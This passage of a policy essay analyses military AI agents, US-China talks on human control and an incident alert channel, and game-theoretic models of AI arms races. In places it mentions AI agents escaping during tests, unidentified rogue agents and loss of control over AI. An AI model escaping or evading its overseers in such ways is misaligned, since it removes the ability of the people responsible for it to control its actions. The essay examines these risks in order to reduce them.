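An exemption for armed forces doesn't limit whom they may act against. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Officers in the unit refused, and the coup collapsed. A leader with enough military agents would need far fewer people to agree to such an attack. Agents trained to refuse illegal orders might do so, but a government planning to misuse them could have that training removed.

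A rule that people must decide major actions offers little protection against domestic repression, since the leader who orders a crackdown is a person. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to help either, because few governments would let a rival examine how they police their own citizens. The remaining protection is domestic law, such as the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which restricts the use of the US Army as a police force, and the willingness of courts and officers to enforce it. Even a services-only order without exemptions would not remove the danger, because bounded services can do much of the surveillance that a repressive government wants. Agents would mainly let the government act on that surveillance with fewer people.

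### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No services-only order binds the United States or China, and neither has proposed one, so their militaries need no exemption to build agents. Talks between the two countries have covered human control and warnings about incidents, and both topics would matter under any of the three exemptions.

President Joe Biden and Xi made the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons at a meeting in Lima that November, and both governments included it in their written accounts. The 2026 agreement covered a wider subject but was less well documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20, 2026, that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement in Shenzhen the day before about AI in military decisions. He called AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,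 Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions."

The Chinese account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. China's foreign ministry didn't mention limits on military systems either, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. "Human control" could include Bessent's rule, but it could equally describe a civilian chatbot that people can switch off.

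The American state-funded broadcaster VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. Bessent has some indirect support. American officials said during the same week that the two presidents had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to the Romanian channel Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which cites The Guardian. But discussing a need is weaker than agreeing on a rule. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it would be reasonable to treat Bessent's statement as evidence of what the American side wants, and perhaps of what Xi didn't object to.

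Bessent also stated two different rules, saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in major actions. He presumably meant the narrower rule, because the broader one would affect automatic guns such as the Phalanx. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

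Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. According to Antena 3, the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. If an officer spent five minutes on each target, 1,000 approvals would take about 83 hours, or the work of 11 officers on eight-hour shifts. An army could therefore have officers approve every strike in a bombing campaign of that scale, though five minutes may not be long enough to catch a mistake.

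Approval of the whole operation would permit much more. A soldier could meet the requirement for human involvement by setting the conditions for an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE and launching it. The agent could then take every later step, including major ones, without a person's involvement. Smaller intrusions might not count as major, even if there were thousands of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should work them out beforehand.

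The agreement hasn't slowed the competition. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

The two governments also disagree on who should write wider rules. Trump told the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, although he also called for care. He had told reporters that he and Xi both thought guardrails were good. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental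 dialogue* (2026). A resolution modeled on 1540 would need both countries' consent. It would restrict only private groups, so it is probably the easiest global rule for Washington to accept, but even that would be hard to reconcile with Trump's language.

UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on November 21, 2026, without a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states wanted binding rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed the plan. The conference decides by consensus, and it agreed only to keep working on possible rules until 2028.

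### The incident channel

A warning system would be the most useful tool for joint action against rogue agents, and the United States and China have at least agreed to build one. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026, to cover AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Within a week, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

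The channel was not working by mid-November. According to VOA (2026), citing Reuters, contacts still ran mostly through senior officials who knew each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent listed a direct channel among his aims for the talks, but he did not announce in the CNBC interview that it had opened.

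In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel has no comparable public definition of which incidents to report. Such a definition would have to cover cases in which a government doesn't know that an agent is its own. OpenAI was slow to recognize its own agents, and a classified program with fewer people reading the logs might be slower. A useful rule would therefore let a state report an unidentified agent without saying whether it came from one of the state's own laboratories.

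The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Relations between the two armed forces have improved since then. Their crisis-communications group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But an agreement on preventing accidents between the two forces was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

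## When a holdout starts an arms race

A government that sees a rival's army building agents may build its own, perhaps only to protect its hospitals and power stations. But its neighbors can see the program more easily than the motive, and an agent that can defend one country's networks can probably attack another's. If the neighbors build agents too, every country involved may end up less safe than if nobody had started, a problem known as the security dilemma.

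How bad an arms race gets depends partly on the weapons. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis reduced the problem to whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell its neighbor's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Defensive and offensive weapons look different | They look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defending is easier | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Arming causes alarm, but each state can still be fairly safe |
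| Attacking is easier | A peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and an aggressor gives itself away | Each state has to arm in ways that threaten the others |

The bottom right corner is the most dangerous. Leaders can also misjudge which corner they are in. In 1914 many European generals expected a quick attack to win, so each army wanted to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders the advantage on the western front for most of the war.

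### Where AI services fall

The hospital's flaw-finder returns the same list whether the customer wants to repair the billing program or break into it. If a foreign cyber command uploads the program, it can use the list to get into every hospital that hasn't made the repairs. An outsider who could see only the service and its computers would not know which use the customer intended.

The customer's next step is easier to see. A government that reports a flaw to the software's maker largely gives up the chance to exploit it, because the maker can publish a fix. The United States has an official procedure for deciding which flaws to report, but it keeps some secret. The National Security Agency reportedly used the flaw behind EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Rivals can count the flaws a government reports, but they don't know how many it has kept secret.

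Some other services are easier to classify. A service that writes software and proves it secure protects its owner without attacking anyone. Missile interceptors look different from the missiles they shoot down, but a state that can stop retaliation can also attack more safely. This is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited interceptors in 1972.

The balance between attacking and defending software may change over time. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, more searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Cybersecurity could therefore start in the most dangerous cell of Jervis's table and move out of it if owners repair flaws faster than new ones appear.

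Until then, governments would have trouble judging who was ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. Two rival governments could each conclude that they would win a war. A government could also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Even an unfounded fear of losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack could make a government quick to fire.

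### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose between restraint, which means using only AI services, and building military agents. The numbers below are illustrative values for how good each outcome is for a state, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 10 (rival gets 10) | 0 (rival gets 8) |
| State builds | 8 (rival gets 0) | 5 (rival gets 5) |

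A state that builds agents while its rival holds back gains power over that rival, which is left exposed. But the builder has to pay for its agents and risks one escaping, so it does worse than if both had held back. If both build, they face the same expense and risk, and neither gains much of an advantage.

Both states prefer joint restraint to everything else, and if each expects it, neither has a reason to build. But if each expects the other to build, building is the better choice for both. The result depends on p, the probability that a state gives to its rival's restraint. Restraining is worth 10p on average, and building is worth 8p + 5(1 − p), which simplifies to 5 + 3p. Restraint pays if

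10p ≥ 5 + 3p, so p ≥ 5/7, or about 71 percent

A government that is 80 percent confident its rival will hold back expects a payoff of 8 from restraint and 7.4 from building. At 70 percent, restraint gives 7 and building gives 7.1, so it builds. Two states that would both rather avoid an arms race can start one because each sees a 30 percent chance that the other will build.

The threshold depends on how much a state loses from each of two possible mistakes. Here, it loses 5 units if it restrains while its rival builds (0 instead of 5) and 2 if it builds while its rival restrains (8 instead of 10). The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, and the next table shows how it changes with the payoffs.

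| Change | Cost of restraining by mistake | Cost of building by mistake | Restraint pays if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 5/7 (71%) |
| Early warning raises the restrained state's 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Joint restraint is worth 20 | 5 | 12 | 5/17 (29%) |
| A lone builder gets 12 | 5 | None; building gains 2 | Never pays |
| A lone builder gets 12 and joint restraint is worth 20 | 5 | 8 | 5/13 (38%) |
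| Every payoff doubles | 10 | 4 | 5/7 (71%) |

Early warning helps because a state that learns of its rival's program in time can start to catch up. Catching up is harder with agents than with nuclear weapons because breakout can be so quick. When the payoff for building alone is 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race.

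The threshold is harder to reach when there are more states. Suppose a state has nine rivals and is exposed if even one of them builds. If each rival is 95 percent likely to show restraint, and they decide independently, the chance that all nine do is only 63 percent. The state should show restraint only if each rival is at least about 96 percent likely to do the same.

An open holdout has already chosen to build, so p is zero. Restraint then gives the other state 0, while building gives it 5. Early warning raises the 0 only to 3. Restraint is the better choice against a known builder only if it gives more than 5, which requires a defense that works without agents. If AI services could raise the 0 to 6, restraint would be better whether or not the rival built, as long as a lone builder still got only 8.

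### When a disaster would hurt both sides

The game so far has mostly covered what states gain and lose to each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a harm that falls on everyone, loss of control over the AI. It models two states that can race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and the harm to a state from catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning.

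In the simpler game, restraint never pays when a lone builder gets 12, but the same risk can change that. Suppose each state's program has a 15 percent chance of a disaster that costs both states 20 units, and that two disasters would cost no more than one. A single program then has an expected cost of 3 to each state. The lone builder's payoff falls from 12 to 9, which is less than the 10 from joint restraint. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of trust again, and restraint pays if p is at least 71 percent. If the disaster would cost more than about 39 units, restraint pays even against a state that is certain to build, because a second program adds more danger than protection.

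Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds:

- In "Safe Harmony", both sides fear disaster so much that each pauses whatever the other does.
- In "Trust", both prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to pause.
- In "Preemption", the fear of losing outweighs the fear of disaster, and both race.
- In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

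A weaker holdout facing a cautious great power would be in Subversion. Preemption is most likely when the two sides are nearly equal. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage or when neither side is sure the technology is possible.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters signed by leading researchers and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the decision would rest with a few leaders, who may not share the public's fears. The study hasn't been peer reviewed. Two of its seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which published some of these letters and campaigns for a pause. A pause on superintelligence would also leave armies free to use weaker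 agents.

### How rivalry and information affect safety

A state that decides to build still has to choose how carefully to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

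Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap of Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team prefers to let the leader win if es is no greater than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of

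s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

At full enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.3 takes 30 percent of full precautions, so the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If the gap were 0.6, or if the teams were half as hostile, the risk would be 40 percent.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following average risks when teams know different amounts:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
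|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every column. A higher µ also lowers it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in this example, though in some conditions extra teams lower it.

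More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. The race is safest in this model when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but governments can't choose not to know theirs.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the result partly to the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Their model lets luck play a part, as in the earlier contest formula. Openness may then lead close rivals to cut corners, but it makes rivals who are far apart compete less. When small leads don't settle the race, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race safer.

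Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk then goes up, because trailing teams take more chances and each team is tempted to leave precautions to the others. Their version probably fits military agents better, because a small lead in AI seldom decides a war and a trailing army's agent can escape as easily as a leading army's.

Inspectors could therefore help or harm, depending on what they report. If they report only that a rival has begun to build agents, they provide the early warning that makes restraint less risky. If they also report that the rival is a month behind, both armies may decide to skip a month of testing. Drexler's structured transparency, which reveals one fact and conceals the rest, could in principle let inspectors give the warning without disclosing the size of the lead.

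### Uncertainty, abundance and the late pivot

Drexler thinks two lasting features of advanced AI will push states toward cooperation. One is uncertainty. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he argues that no competitor can confidently predict how far and fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. A state therefore can't count on winning a race for dominance. If a state did become confident of winning, he warns, its rival might see an existential threat and strike first.

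In the two-state game, both points lower a lone builder's expected payoff. If it falls from 12 to 8, joint restraint becomes possible. But each state is also uncertain about what its rival is doing, which lowers p. A government could reasonably think that dominance is a bad bet and still build agents because it can't tell whether its rival agrees.

Drexler's other argument is about abundance. Suppose two equal states share the world's resources, and AI multiplies those resources a thousandfold. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that getting 90 percent instead of 50 would then matter less to a state than making sure the growth happened. He assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction.

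On that assumption, sharing equally would multiply each state's wealth by 1,000, and dominance would multiply the winner's by 1,800. If a failed bid for dominance would leave a state as rich as it is today, the state should try only when it is at least 92 percent sure of success, because the logarithm of 1,000 is 92 percent of the logarithm of 1,800. If AI only doubled the world's resources, the threshold would be 54 percent.

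The argument works only if abundance raises the value of sharing by more than it raises the value of winning. If every payoff doubles, the threshold stays at 5/7. Logarithmic utility is a plausible account of how people value wealth, but leaders who want power or security may value a larger share for its own sake. A state with 90 percent of the world's resources could also build far more weapons than everyone else.

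Drexler accepts that abundance weakens the motive for conflict but doesn't make anyone secure. He says that to escape the security dilemma, states also need defenses that work and a way to verify that others aren't preparing to attack. These requirements are close to Jervis's two questions, and Drexler expects AI to help with both, partly through defensive deployments far larger than the weapons they face.

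He wants states to prepare plans for a late change of course, which he calls a pivot. Until then, states keep competing while analysts in each country work out how AI could speed up defenses and verification, and how their government's view of its interests might change. The analysts also talk informally with their counterparts in rival countries. Leaders can later adopt plans they never commissioned. During the pivot, the rivals begin with limited steps that each can check, then change their forces quickly.

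This preparation is cheap and needs no treaty, so it is worth starting whatever the holdout does. The weak point is the years of competition beforehand, when each new agent program gives rivals another reason to lower p and creates officers and contractors who want it to continue. Drexler partly anticipates this when he says that actions that damage relations look worse if conflict isn't inevitable. He also suggests that a government could use its growing strength to make rivals see the dangers they share instead of to extract concessions, but the rivals may not be able to tell which it is doing.

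### The case for keeping a lead

Many people in Washington think the safest course is to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would prevent an authoritarian state from getting superintelligence first. He added that the United States could use part of its lead to make its systems safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the point about safety, since a leader with a wide lead can take more precautions.

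Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan leaves out how the rival would respond. China might go to war before the United States had superintelligence. Even after that point, the plan would work only if China accepted American terms or could be disarmed with tolerable losses. An American monopoly could also help a dictator within the United States. The lead would make AI safer only if the government used it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

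A lead may also be hard to keep. In their 2025 paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that well-equipped spies could steal a leading company's model, and they don't expect companies' security to be good enough to prevent this any time soon. They also doubt that a small lead would let one state dominate another. An army might need AI far ahead of its rival's, not just one version ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that they think supporters of racing have in mind. A lone racer gets 4, each side gets 3 if neither races, each gets 2 if both do, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1, for three reasons:

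- A race raises several separate risks, including preventive war, misuse and loss of control. Making AI do what its owner wants would remove only some of these.
- Laws and public institutions adapt slowly, and faster AI research doesn't speed them up much.
- If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a state that wins the race may still be unable to dominate, and it has no advantage if it loses control of its AI.

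Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, but their revised payoffs still favor racing. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Restraint is therefore as good as racing only if the state is certain that its rival will hold back too. The case for restraint depends on changing the payoffs further, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend deterrence, verification and enforcement. A penalty that took one unit from a lone racer's payoff would lower the confidence required from 100 percent to 50 percent.

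They also make an argument that the payoffs don't capture. A state that races convinces its rival that a race is under way, so predicting a race may start one. This is a strong reason for a government not to go first. But they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They call that condition unrealistic, because nobody is guaranteed to race and a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to. A great power that has publicly refused to give up its agents comes close to meeting that condition, although it might still change its mind.

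Supporters of a lead can also argue that one state's restraint wouldn't stop anyone else. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, answered that a unilateral pause would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This objection has much less force against a joint pause in which each side can check the other's compliance.

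The 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues shares two authors with the 2025 one, so the two aren't independent. Its most useful proposal for dealing with a holdout is that states share methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. States can share AI control methods without an agreement, and they have reason to, because a rival that lost control of its agents would endanger everyone.

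But sharing has a drawback in the two-state game. Suppose it lowers each program's risk of disaster from 15 to 5 percent in the version where a lone builder gets 12 before subtracting the expected loss from disaster. That loss falls from 3 to 1, so the lone builder gets 11, which is again more than the 10 from joint restraint. Both states now build, and each gets about 3. At the higher risk, each would have got 10 from joint restraint or about −0.5 from a race. Safer agents therefore make an arms race less harmful but more likely, so sharing is most clearly worthwhile once a race has begun.

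### Which game are states in?

The right response to a holdout depends on why it refuses. If it fears that others will build, reassurance and inspection might persuade it to stop. If it expects to gain from building alone, reassurance would only make its attempt easier. In either case, it might say in public that it is defending itself.

Some of the evidence would concern the payoffs. Armies could run exercises in which one side uses agents and the other only services. If the services withstood the agents, a state that chose not to build agents would have less to fear, and a state that built them alone would have less to gain. Defenders could also measure whether owners fix flaws faster than new ones appear, and developers could report how often agents escape during tests. Little of this is public, and armies would probably keep their exercise results secret.

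Other evidence would be about what governments expect of one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to general AI was under way. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies released many leading models for anyone to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They also noted that Washington had loosened some limits on selling chips to China.

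The signs are less reassuring for military agents. A government can ignore superintelligence and still want agents that break into networks or command drones. The American budget request for autonomous warfare, the Army's work on self-copying cyber agents and China's purchase requests for drone swarms all suggest serious competition. Washington also tightened its chip limits in November 2026. None of this shows whether either side is acting from fear or ambition, since both motives would lead to much the same purchases.

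A government could learn more from how a rival responds to restraint. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with little warning, and the following month it exploded the largest bomb in history. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. That August the three countries signed a treaty banning such tests. The Soviet Union had exploited one pause and accepted another less than two years later, so one response isn't enough to establish what a rival wants.

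Both responses were at least visible, because instruments in other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Nobody outside an army can see whether it has stopped running its agents. A government that wanted to test a rival in this way would have to pause something the rival could observe, such as building new data centers, and ask the rival to pause something observable in return.
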